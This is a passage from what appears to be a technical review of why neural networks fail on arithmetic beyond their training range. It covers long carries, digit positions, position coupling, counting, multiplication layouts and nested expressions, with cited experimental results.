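If a model writes its answer from right to left, it can work out each carry from the previous column alone, using the two digits being added and the answer digit it wrote there. The carry out of a column is 1 exactly when the sum of its two digits is greater than the answer digit. For example, if the two digits add up to 9 and the model wrote 0, a carry came in and another goes out. If it wrote 9, there is no carry in or out.

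A long carry is then the same one-bit state repeated from column to column. In a long random sum, about 5% of columns have digits that add up to 9 and an incoming carry of 1. A carry through 30 columns repeats that familiar case 30 times, so the model no longer has to recognize a pattern that occurs once in 10³⁰ attempts.

Kim and No tested this by changing only the order in which their trained networks filled in the answer. The table gives the percentage of sums with every digit correct. "Standard" training hides answer digits at random, and the network learns to restore them. PUMA trains on partly filled answers whose visible digits are in the positions where the network was most confident. PAPL gives extra weight to digits the network already predicts well.

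| Training | Order of filling | Random sums | Run of 4 or more | 12 or more | 20 or more | 28 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Most confident first | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Standard | Lowest digit first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PUMA | Most confident first | 99.9 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 90.8 |
| PUMA | Lowest digit first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
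| PAPL | Most confident first | 99.9 | 91.4 | 61.8 | 46.2 | 2.6 |
| PAPL | Lowest digit first | 99.9 | 94.2 | 72.4 | 58.0 | 3.0 |

With the right order, the standard and PUMA networks solved every test sum with a long run. A set of 20,000 random training sums has only about a 0.5% chance of including even one run of eight columns, so these networks almost certainly handled runs several times longer than any in training. The right order barely helped the PAPL network on the longest runs. The order makes the carry easy to find, but this helps only if the network has learned to use the carry.

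Filling in the lowest digit first also helped LLaDA-8B, a much larger masked diffusion model trained on general text. On 200 sums with a carry chain of 28 columns, it got 183 right in its usual order and all 200 when it started with the lowest digit.

The benefit comes from the model using each finished digit to compute the next. Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU also read and wrote numbers lowest bit first, but it produced all the output digits at once, so it couldn't use any of them to compute the others.

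Other evidence on reversed answers is mixed. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites two earlier studies in which reversal let models learn addition from far fewer examples. But Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found that small Transformers learned to add four numbers more slowly with reversed answers. When Dalton asked the final version of Olmo-3-7B to write its answers backwards, its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 85.9% in the usual order. However, the two figures come from different addition problems, and the model may have had little practice at writing numbers backwards. Reversal changes the format as well as the carry problem, so a model generally has to train on it.

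Writing the carry down has the same effect more directly. In the scratchpad that Nye and colleagues used, an entry such as "C: 1" gives the model the carry, so it doesn't have to work it out from the previous column. Dalton found some evidence that models use such entries. Blocking the final model's access to two neighbouring statements, one that produced a carry and one that used it, changed the digit in question more often than blocking a random pair. But it also disrupted other digits, so the lost carry may not explain the whole effect. Neither remedy deals with changes in the digits' positions, which can also cause failures.

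### Putting more carries in the training data

Another remedy keeps the same format but makes the rare cases more common in the training data. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) describes training sets of three-digit sums with equal numbers of examples that have zero, one, two and three carries. The researchers drew random sums and discarded some from the groups that were too common. About 14% of uniformly random sums of numbers from 0 to 999 have a carry in all three columns, so balancing raises their share to 25%. Accuracy on these sums was 98.2%, compared with 95.9% for a training set balanced only by number of digits.

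For longer numbers, the change in frequency can be far larger. If one training example in a hundred contains a six-place carry, such carries become thousands of times more common than in random 20-digit sums. The method still requires someone to know which cases are rare, and it can't produce a carry longer than the training numbers. Price and colleagues encountered this length limit when their hard examples corrected errors on 20-digit sums but not on 30-digit sums. Overcoming it requires correct answers to longer sums, either from people or from the model itself.

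### Hard carries with more numbers

*Shattered Compositionality* also tests rare carries in Transformers without making the numbers longer. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add two, three or four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999, and to write the answer with the lowest digit first. They then ran a hard-carry test on models that scored above 97% on ordinary sums. In this test, every number has three digits and every column produces the largest possible carry.

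Adding k numbers produces a carry of at most k − 1, and this largest carry becomes much rarer as k grows. *Biorthogonal eigenvectors of the Holte carry matrix and cascade-free enumeration* (2026) gives a formula for the probability of each carry in a random column, which can be used to calculate how often ordinary training sums meet the test's conditions.

| Numbers added | Largest carry | Share of random training sums | Accuracy on hard carries |
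|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6% | 99.48% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.01% | 95.17% |

Accuracy falls as the cases become rarer, but much less than in the Neural GPU. The four-number training set had a million examples, so it would have contained about 100 sums of this kind, and the model still solved 95% of such sums in the test. Writing the digits in reverse may have helped, since each answer digit gives information about the next carry.

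The decline probably has other causes besides rarity. Adding four numbers is harder in other ways, and accuracy also fell from 99.98% to 97.07% on a separate test in which all the numbers shared their first two digits. Zhao and colleagues don't give the exact accuracy on ordinary sums, so it's unclear how much of the decline is due to hard carries. Their test also stays within three columns, so it covers rare carries but not longer ones.

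Carry errors in large language models can have a simpler cause. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, did poorly on long additions. Many of their errors were in borderline columns, where the models carried a 1 from a total of 9 or failed to carry from a total of 10. These errors were largely consistent with the same independent chance of failure at each borderline column. Longer numbers contain more borderline columns, so accuracy can fall even if no single column is harder than those in short sums.

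## Digits in unfamiliar positions: three-digit sums after complete two-digit training

Two-digit sums contain all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, but a model trained on every two-digit sum can fail on three-digit sums. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small Transformers on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. The basic model has one layer and represents each character as 16 numbers. It reads a sum such as 49+07= and writes the answer, 056, from left to right.

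The model does not write down carries, so it has to work out each one from the digits of the problem, as in the direct addition of the previous section. Its steps are therefore harder than one would expect from the 200 cases.

### The same sums with extra zeros

The first test changed only how the sums looked, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056. Averaged over five training runs, the share of completely correct answers fell from 92.0% to 0.08%. (The 92.0% is itself a score on sums from the training set, so the model had not fully learned even those.)

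The extra zeros move almost every character. If the marker at the start of the text is position 0, the equals sign moves from position 6 to position 8. In training, position 8 always held the middle digit of the answer, and the model had to write the last digit next. Now it has to write the first digit of the answer after position 8. The longer layout also uses three positions at the end that no two-digit sum reaches.

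Shintani then added the padded versions of the same 10,000 sums to the training data. Accuracy rose to 44.3% on padded sums and dropped to 58.9% on the original layout. The training data now included the padded test sums, so the 44.3% measures how well a tiny model learned two layouts at once. The model got none right on genuine three-digit sums such as 241 + 320, which carry nothing into the hundreds.

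### A hundreds digit that was only ever a carry

In the padded sums, both numbers have a zero in the hundreds column, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produced a carry and 0 if it didn't. Training covers all 200 cases in some column, but only two of them in the hundreds column. A model that just copies the carry into the hundreds place makes no mistakes in training, but on 241 + 320 it would write 0 there instead of 5.

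To test for this, Shintani compared the network's raw scores for the flag digit and the true digit, before they were converted to probabilities. Across three kinds of sum, the flag digit led by 99 to 288 points. It still led by 102 to 336 points after the network trained on extra copies of familiar examples, which served as the control. Training on new data aimed at the carries instead put the true digit ahead by 30 to 110 points. Both had the same amount of extra training, so the content of the new data made the difference.

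This repair needs correct answers to hard instances, because sums of numbers with a zero in the hundreds place are consistent with both a carry flag and a proper hundreds digit, no matter how many a developer collects.

### Correct upper digits, wrong lower ones

The new data improved accuracy on the upper digits much more than on the whole answer. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the model got the first two of the four answer digits right 68.9% of the time, up from 0.02%. But when those two were right, the last two were both right only 4.8% of the time, so 3.3% of answers were completely correct.

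Shintani next compared four sets of extra training data, all the same size. This experiment started from a model that already handled carries better, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the 3.3%. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers.

| Added examples | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
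| Upper digits only | 32.6 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Lower digits only | 39.6 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| Lower digits alongside correct upper digits | 54.1 | 70.0 | 58.5 |

Practice on the lower digits helped most when the correct upper digits were already in place, which is also the case when the model writes an answer from left to right. The ranking was the same for a larger, two-layer model, which reached 72% to 75% with the best data. When that model got the first two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only error in 95% to 97% of cases.

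A last round of training examples targeted the tens digit. Accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands rose from 66.4% to 82.2%, and was higher than the control's in nine of ten paired runs. Shintani calls the remaining fault a "tens-sign error" because the digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Random guessing would produce much the same pattern, because the correct tens digit in random sums averages about 6.1 when the column produces no carry and 2.8 when it does, while guesses average 4.5 in both cases. The improvement from the targeted data is therefore better evidence of a specific weakness than the direction of the errors is.

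### Why a random hold-out misses the problem

A common way to test a model is to hold out a random part of the data. Shintani shows that this would reveal little, using a simple program that only looks up combinations of digits and carries it has seen before. Given a random 80% of the two-digit sums, the program solves every sum in the other 20%. Even the rarest of the 200 combinations occurs 45 times, so the chance that a random split leaves any particular one out of the training data is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

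The held-out sums also keep the two-digit layout. The equals sign is in the same position, and the first digit of the answer still only shows whether there was a carry. A network could score perfectly on this test and still have every fault described above.

Withholding a whole group of cases makes a harder test. The program scored zero when the split removed certain pairs of ones digits, certain combinations of tens digits and carries, or sustained carries. But these splits remove some of the 200 cases, and the three-digit failures occur even with all 200 present, so a tester also needs to change the layout.

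Shintani's results come from one author's experiments with one tiny design, and the order of the stages may be specific to that design. The models wrote no intermediate steps and wrote the highest digit first, which makes addition harder. The study is most useful for showing that a model can be trained on every part of the rule and still fail almost completely on three-digit sums.

### How a model keeps track of position

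A Transformer needs to represent order, and most designs do so with a positional encoding. The simplest kind, a learned absolute encoding, stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each position and adds it to the vector for the character there. The network therefore receives a 7 in position 3 and a 7 in position 10 as different inputs, even if the step rule treats them alike.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, prove that such a model learns nothing about positions beyond its longest training example. Training adjusts each position's vector according to its effect on the loss, and the vector for a position that never appears in training has no effect. That vector stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay.

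One-layer models were trained to copy the second-to-last symbol in sequences of 8 to 16 symbols. With learned absolute positions, accuracy fell from 100% to about 7% as soon as the sequences were longer than those in training. Guessing would give 5%. Stretching or rescaling the trained positions to cover the longer sequences didn't help.

A relative encoding uses the distance between two characters instead. The rotary encoding, a popular version, rotates each vector that attention compares by an angle proportional to its position. If one vector turns by nθ and the other by tθ, their positions affect the match only through (t − n)θ. A model that has learned to look one place back can therefore do so anywhere. In the copying task, the rotary model still scored 83% on sequences of 48 symbols. Its accuracy declined because the extra symbols diluted its attention.

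Addition is harder than this because digits in the same column are further apart when the numbers are longer. Training on up to 30 digits covers distances up to 31, but a 100-digit sum requires a distance of 101.

### Finding the right digits

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, identified finding the correct digits to add as the main difficulty. Their models, trained on sums of up to 10 digits, often added neighbouring digits instead of the correct ones when given 11-digit sums.

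The study's best method labelled each column with a letter, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2+a3b9=a8b1 and the model could match letters instead of counting places. The method also reversed the digits and used a relative position encoding with randomized positions. After training on up to 40 digits, the best of ten runs solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. Without the letters, none of the encodings the study tested worked on longer sums.

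Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, moved the labels into the positional encoding. Digits in the same column receive the same position number, wherever they stand in the text. This is their example for 653 + 49 = 702, with the answer written backwards and padded with a zero:

| Character | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
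| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The ones digits 3, 9 and 2 are all numbered 8. The model finds the digits of a column by matching these numbers, and this rule is the same for sums of any length.

The numbering starts at 6 here only because training picks the starting number at random. Short sums can then use high position numbers as well as low ones, so training covers every position vector up to a maximum the developer chooses in advance. However, models with random starts but ordinary consecutive numbering generalized poorly, so they also needed the matching between columns.

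With both, one-layer models trained on up to 10, 20 and 30 digits reached a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 70, 135 and 200 digits respectively. The chosen maximum did not allow sums longer than 200 digits.

Position coupling does much of the finding, one of the three jobs that Xiao and Liu distinguish, but the model still has to apply the rule. Shintani also tried a simplified form of coupling, which improved accuracy on individual digits in the padded sums but produced no completely correct answers. The two results are compatible because Shintani's models wrote the highest digit first, while Cho and colleagues found that small models did best with reversed answers and zero-padding.

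### A fixed amount to read at each step

Position coupling alone doesn't help when the number of relevant digits grows. To write the ones digit of a sum of 30 numbers, a model that answers directly has to use 30 ones digits. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, solved this by adding a scratchpad of running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96, the model sees and completes this line:

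057+048+096=000>750>501>102

The numbers after the equals sign are the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, with their digits reversed. To write the first digit of the last total, the model needs only the 6 from 096 and the 5 from 501. The number of digits it needs at each step stays the same no matter how many numbers it adds.

Each character has two position numbers. One identifies its column. The other is the same for a number and the running total it joins, so 096 and 501 share it. Both start at random values during training, for the same reason as before.

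The models trained on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. A two-layer model had a median accuracy of at least 90% on every combination tested, up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct characters in a row, so if errors are independent, 90% accuracy means about one error per 10,000 characters. Models with the same scratchpad but other positional methods failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

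Attention patterns in the trained networks supported the explanation. With the scratchpad and coupling, each part of the attention mechanism mostly focused on one digit of the problem and one digit of the scratchpad. A model with neither, given 11 numbers to add, spread its attention over 11 digits at once.

The same approach worked less well for multiplication, which needs a longer scratchpad and three position numbers per character. After training on factors of up to 10 digits, median accuracy was at least 78.55% for multiplying a number of up to 20 digits by one of up to 15 digits.

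*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for these results. It proves that, in an idealized model of attention, learning carries over to longer texts if each new token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The proof also requires those earlier tokens to be close together, unless the model uses position coupling.

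The method requires a developer to know which parts of a problem belong together, which is easy for columns of digits but much harder for, say, a legal argument. Golowich and colleagues relax this requirement somewhat by training the model to predict the position numbers itself, which helps when those numbers depend on the input.

Fixing the positions also doesn't remove other effects of length. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) tested simple models on tasks where order doesn't matter. Models trained on up to 16 items picked out the item with the highest value with 99.6% accuracy on 16 items, but only 62.5% on 2,048. Attention averages over more items as the input grows, so the later parts of the network receive output that varies less than it did in training.

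### Lucky and unlucky training runs

The 98% that Zhou and colleagues reported was the best result of ten runs. All ten used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They all had almost no training error and solved sums of the trained lengths perfectly, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the data also changed the results, and a model ten times larger was no more consistent.

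Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, ran a similar experiment with hundreds of random seeds, training on up to 35 digits and testing on 40. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed. One-layer models never succeeded, even with perfect accuracy on the trained lengths, whereas one layer was enough with position coupling. The two groups resemble those that Price and colleagues found for long carries in the Neural GPU.

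A possible explanation comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They found that language models acquire some abilities suddenly, when they learn to attend to the right tokens, and that the timing depends on the random seed. Copying the learned attention patterns into an earlier version of the same model recovered most of the ability. They didn't study long addition, but finding the right digits is the same kind of problem.

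This variation matters for learning from easy problems because results on easy problems don't identify the good runs. Zhou and colleagues could choose the best of ten runs because they had the answers to 100-digit sums. Cho and colleagues report medians over several runs, but even they chose which version of each model to keep by its loss on 200-digit sums. A computer can easily calculate those answers, but a developer without reliable answers to hard problems couldn't make either choice.

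## Numbers and symbols larger than any seen in training

The coin counter in the first section has trouble at 21 because its training stopped at 20. What makes 21 unfamiliar depends on how the model writes it.

Suppose a model learns to count from examples that stop at 99, and each number is a single token. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token it can read. No training example links the vector for 100 to those for 99 or 101, so the vector carries no information about the number's size, much like the untrained position vectors in the previous section. Writing 100 is also difficult, because each training step raises the score of the right token and lowers the scores of all the others, and 100 is never the right token.

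If the model writes numbers in digits, 100 consists of a 1 and two 0s, which it has used many times. To add one, it starts from the last digit and works left. Each digit either stays the same or goes up by one, and when a 9 goes up, it becomes 0 and the digit to its left also goes up. With ten digits and two options for each, there are 20 cases, and counting up to 99 covers all of them if the model writes single-digit numbers with a leading zero.

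| Step | One token per number | Separate digits |
|---|---|---|
| 57 → 58 | Both tokens familiar | Familiar digits and length |
| 99 → 100 | Familiar number to read, new token to write | Familiar digits, but a longer number to write |
| 136 → 137 | New tokens to read and write | Familiar digits, but longer numbers to read and write |

When each number has its own token, a number larger than any seen in training is a new state. Splitting numbers into digits lets the model apply the rule to familiar states in new positions, so the remedies in the previous section can help. As a compromise, some large models use one token for each group of up to three digits. Training can easily include every group, but adding two groups and a carry has 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 million cases, compared with 200 for single digits, and covering them all is much harder.

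### Longer counts and larger counts

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers to count from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, the model writes 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. Models whose longest training sequences had at least 60 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 150.

This falls short of what the coin counter needs, because none of the numbers were new. There were only about 155, each with its own token, and training examples could start and end anywhere in that range, so even a short one could run from 140 to 150. The models could therefore learn each number's successor as a separate fact, which wouldn't help with a number outside the range. Positions weren't new either, because the researchers packed several examples into each training text and shifted them by random amounts.

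To find out how the length of a count affected trained models, Zhou and colleagues gave them random numbers in place of a correct count. The models almost always added one to the last number, even when the sequence was longer than any in training. But some wrote the end marker too early at these lengths, which probably explains most of the failures on long counts.

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) studied a harder task, in which a model reads a row of identical items and gives the running count at each one. It again used one token per number. Training rows had 50 items. Test rows had 100, and the scores cover only the last 50. The table shows results for four-layer Transformers with five ways of representing position. Each score is the best of five runs.

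| Training | Number tokens above 50 | More than 50 items | Accuracy beyond 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also recite the numbers from 1 to 100 | Yes | No | 0% |
| Start counts at various numbers, such as 31 | Yes | No | 46% to 99% |
| Also count another kind of item up to 100 | Yes | Only of the other kind | 69% to 100% |
| Give only the last digit of the count | Not needed | No | 12% to 100% |

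The models that recited the numbers did so perfectly, which shows they had learned that 51 follows 50, but they still couldn't connect 51 items with the number 51. Starting the count at other numbers worked well with rotary position encoding, but that model also failed when the test rows were four times as long as the training rows. A single-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time and updates an internal state, generalized perfectly.

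The two studies are compatible because their tasks differ. In Chang and Bisk's task, the model never reads its earlier answers, so it has to work out each total from the items. A model that writes down its running count only has to produce the number after the last one. Chang and Bisk make this point about Zhou and colleagues' task, which they say a model can solve by learning the order of the numbers and when to stop. Short examples that start at 900 should therefore teach a coin counter that writes its count how to handle the steps around 900, without needing a problem with 900 flips.

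### Training on A to M, testing on N to Z

A symbol can also be unfamiliar without standing for a larger number. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* describes a test in which models apply two operations to a short string of letters. One moves the first letter to the end. The other shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that A becomes N and N becomes A. The training strings contained only letters from A to M, and the test strings only letters from N to Z. Here is one of the failures:

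| Step | Correct | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting string | NNNQ | NNNQ |
| Move the first letter to the end | NNQN | AACE |
| Shift each letter 13 places | AADA | NNPR |

The first step is wrong, although the rule for moving a letter is the same for every letter. The model started that step from a correct but unfamiliar state and wrote a string made of letters from its training range. The second step is right for that string, since shifting AACE by 13 places gives NNPR.

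The letters N to Z may not have been completely new to the model, though it had never had to start from them. Shifting a string of letters from A to M by 13 places produces letters from N to Z, so if training used the same two operations, the model had already written them in its answers.

Across the whole test, the share of completely correct solutions fell from 100% to 0%. But it also fell to 0% on strings that put familiar letters in new orders, so unfamiliar letters can't fully explain the drop. These models hadn't learned a general way to move letters, even within the alphabet they trained on.

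The paper's theoretical bound doesn't establish its conclusion that chain-of-thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The bound adds 2BΔ to the training loss, where B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. When the training and test strings have no letters in common, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, even for a model that handles every letter perfectly.

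Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones. The revised paper partly answers this objection by including models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuned versions of the pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. All of them did badly when the problems changed.

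More parameters don't make up for narrow training data. Training only on strings of letters from A to M gives a model of any size no evidence that N behaves like A. Pretraining includes all 26 letters in many contexts, but the results for the two pretrained models cover only new combinations of operations, new numbers of steps and noisy questions, not new letters. The fine-tuning also used 24,000 updates on 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in all, which could teach a model to reproduce one narrow pattern even if it could do more beforehand. Liang and colleagues' results on longer Atom-Task problems also count against a general conclusion.

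Goedecke also objects that the task involves computation with no choice between approaches, and that the paper doesn't compare models with people, who reason badly outside their fields too. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about reasoning in general, but they matter less for the reduction argument, which is about whether a model can apply a fixed rule to new inputs.

There is also evidence that small models can rely on their written steps. *emergent reasoning* (Zhong, 2026) describes small Transformers trained from scratch to simplify expressions with two arithmetic operations and to write one intermediate step. When the training examples contained no errors, the answer depended strongly on that step, so altering it tended to change the answer. The model's second step in the letter example fits this pattern. However, Zhong's numbers ranged from 0 to 96 in both training and testing,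 so the experiment doesn't show what happens with new values.

### How multiplication makes values grow

In multiplication, intermediate values can grow even when every digit appeared in training. One method works through the columns from right to left, adding each column's digit products to the carry from the previous column. For 99 × 99, the largest column total is 81 + 81 + 8 = 170. For 999 × 999 it is 260, and for two n-digit numbers with n ≥ 2 it can reach 90n − 10. If a model is trained on this method only with two-digit numbers, its training data contains no column total above 170.

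Writing out the work differently avoids this growth. If the model multiplies by one digit at a time and then adds the results in pairs, each column of an addition contains only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, but the solution is longer.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model that failed at a step that grows with the problem. The model splits 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and works out the six products. In the examples the researchers inspected, it got the digit products and the zeros right. It then had to add all the products in one step, and multiplying two three-digit numbers produces nine of them. Models trained this way solved none of the multi-digit multiplication problems, although a network of this size can add two numbers almost perfectly. A running total, like the one in Cho and colleagues'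 scratchpad, would replace the long sum with additions of two numbers.

### What an error count can show

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made multiplication a well-known example of the limits of language models. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model, on smaller problems with the working written out. The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on and failed completely on larger ones.

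They divided the errors in the working into types, which are easiest to see in an example. To find 7 × 49, a model should work out 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then add 6 to 28 to get 34, for an answer of 343. Suppose it writes 7 × 9 = 56. This is a local error, because the inputs were right and the result is wrong. If the model then writes 6, carries 5, gets 33 and answers 336, these four results are propagation errors, because each follows correctly from a wrong value. (A restoration error is the reverse, a right value from a faulty calculation.)

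Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that models can carry out single steps but can't combine them into a solution. But one local error produced four propagation errors in the example, so a model that combined its steps perfectly and occasionally got one wrong would show the same pattern. A researcher would need to compare local error rates on familiar and unfamiliar values to detect a shift in step inputs. Dziri and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't involve a shift either, because it assumes that each step has the same chance of error, like the pᵗ formula in the first section.

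On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the working. A test that checks only answers would count these as successful uses of the method.

### Newer models on larger numbers

GPT-4's score is now mainly of historical interest. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit products without written working, but that even frontier models cannot solve five-digit products this way. Written reasoning can greatly improve accuracy. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5's multiplication score rose from 14.2% with minimal reasoning to 97.8% with maximal reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 20.6% to 42.2%.

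Larger numbers still cause failures, although the limit varies between tests. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% on numbers of up to eight digits, smaller models collapsed at four digits, and all of them failed at 15. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025, updated June 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven problems, the hardest of which was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model was credited with solving that problem in May 2025, but the answer key then contained a rounding error, so a correct answer would have been marked wrong. The problem is also a popular example, so its answer may well appear in training data.

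Problems with larger numbers usually take more work. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures this work by multiplying the total number of digits in a problem by the number of non-zero digits. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 10 × 10 = 100, while 50,000 × 70,000 scores only 10 × 2 = 20. Accuracy fell sharply as this measure rose and was often close to zero above 100. The decline could therefore come from extra steps that are each no harder than before. None of these tests checks single steps starting from correct states, and the training data of most of the models is not public, so the results can't show how much of the decline comes from unfamiliar values.

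### A layout that keeps the values small

Researchers disagree about why multiplication is hard for neural networks to learn. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models with two to twelve layers scored below 1% on products of two four-digit numbers after standard fine-tuning. It attributes this to the need to store earlier results and retrieve them when writing later digits. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that this need to connect distant parts of the text comes from how the problem is laid out, not from multiplication itself.

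To multiply two binary numbers, Wei writes them as a grid. Each cell starts as the product of one bit from each number, which is 0 or 1. At every step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up, and each cell in that column passes any carry to the next cell. Every update depends only on a cell and its immediate neighbours. When the values stop changing, the first column contains the answer.

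The layout also keeps the values from growing. After an update, a cell in the first column holds the sum of a remainder of 0 or 1, a carry from the cell before it, and at most one newly arrived 1. If no cell held more than 3 before the update, the carry is at most 1, so the new total is at most 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Since the grid starts with zeros and ones, no cell ever exceeds 3, whether the numbers have six bits or 4,096. Apart from the edges of the grid, the update in the first column depends on two such cells and one arriving bit, so there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cases.

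Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to carry out single updates on grids for numbers of two to six bits. The training examples included intermediate states from random points in the calculation. The network then ran repeatedly, with its output rounded to whole numbers after every step, which stops small errors from building up. It got every test product right at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits, although each of the longer lengths had only 50 test problems. All ten training runs at this network size succeeded, so the result didn't depend on using answers to hard problems to select a successful run.

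Five other networks, including three Transformers, used the same grid and failed on numbers longer than those in training. Wei reports that all five had learned the single update perfectly. This is hard to believe of one of them, which processes each cell without seeing its neighbours and so can't detect the values arriving from them. Wei attributes the Transformers' failure to attention, whose weights change with the size of the grid. If that is right, the unfamiliar part of the input was the grid's size, not the values in its cells. Wei doesn't report single-step accuracy on larger grids, which would test this directly.

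The success depends on considerable help from the designer. The grid contains every product of two bits before the network starts, so the network has to learn only how to move and add them. The network needs about n² cells and n steps to multiply n-bit numbers. Wei tested only binary numbers and expects decimal ones to need a more elaborate encoding, because the product of two digits can be as large as 81.

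## Deeper nesting and taller stacks

In the expression (2 × (3 + (4 × (1 + 5)))), the sum 1 + 5 comes last on the page but has to be worked out first. A solver that reads from left to right has to store "2 ×", "3 +" and "4 ×" until it gets there. Computers keep unfinished work in a stack, a list in which the newest item is the first to come off. The calculations keep only the last digit of each result, so every value stays a single digit. Here is the stack at each step.

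| Step | Unfinished work, oldest first | Calculation | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ×, 3 +, 4 × | 1 + 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 ×, 3 + | 4 × 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 × | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| 4 | None | 2 × 7 | 4 |

The rule combines two digits with one of two operations, so it has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, as many as column addition. Expressions with a single pair of brackets cover all 200. Thirty levels of brackets add no new inputs, but the model has to find the one calculation it can do among as many as 29 unfinished ones and leave the rest unchanged.

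An expression's depth is the number of bracket levels it has, which is 4 here. Depth and stack height can differ. The expression ((((1 + 5) × 4) + 3) × 2) has the same depth and the same answer, but a solver can do each calculation as soon as it has read the next number, so no operation has to wait.

### Failure at the first new depth

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained looped Transformers on expressions of depths 1 and 2. Much like the Neural GPU, a looped Transformer passes its input through the same layers repeatedly, so it can compute for longer on deeper problems. The training data contained every expression of depth 1, and therefore every case of the rule.

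The three tasks were arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, Boolean logic with "and", "or" and "not", and ListOps, which applies operations such as "maximum" and "median" to short lists of digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each range covers three ways of representing position.

| Task | Guessing | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 | 73–100 | 10–23 | 5–18 | 0–5 |
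| Boolean | 50 | 98–100 | 50–61 | 27–50 | 12–48 |
| ListOps | 10 | 97–100 | 37–43 | 12–20 | 7–12 |

Accuracy on arithmetic and Boolean expressions fell most of the way to chance at the first new depth. Accuracy on ListOps declined more slowly, perhaps because a maximum or minimum can be right even when one of its inputs is wrong. The researchers also gave the models the true depth, which determined how many times to loop.

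These scores include only training runs that reached 95% accuracy on both training depths. For arithmetic and ListOps, only one run in five did so with each way of representing position, so the evidence on those tasks is limited. The other runs had not finished learning when training stopped.

If one pass turned a depth-3 expression into an ordinary depth-2 expression, the next pass would start from something familiar. But nothing forces the numbers inside the network into that form, as in the Neural GPU.

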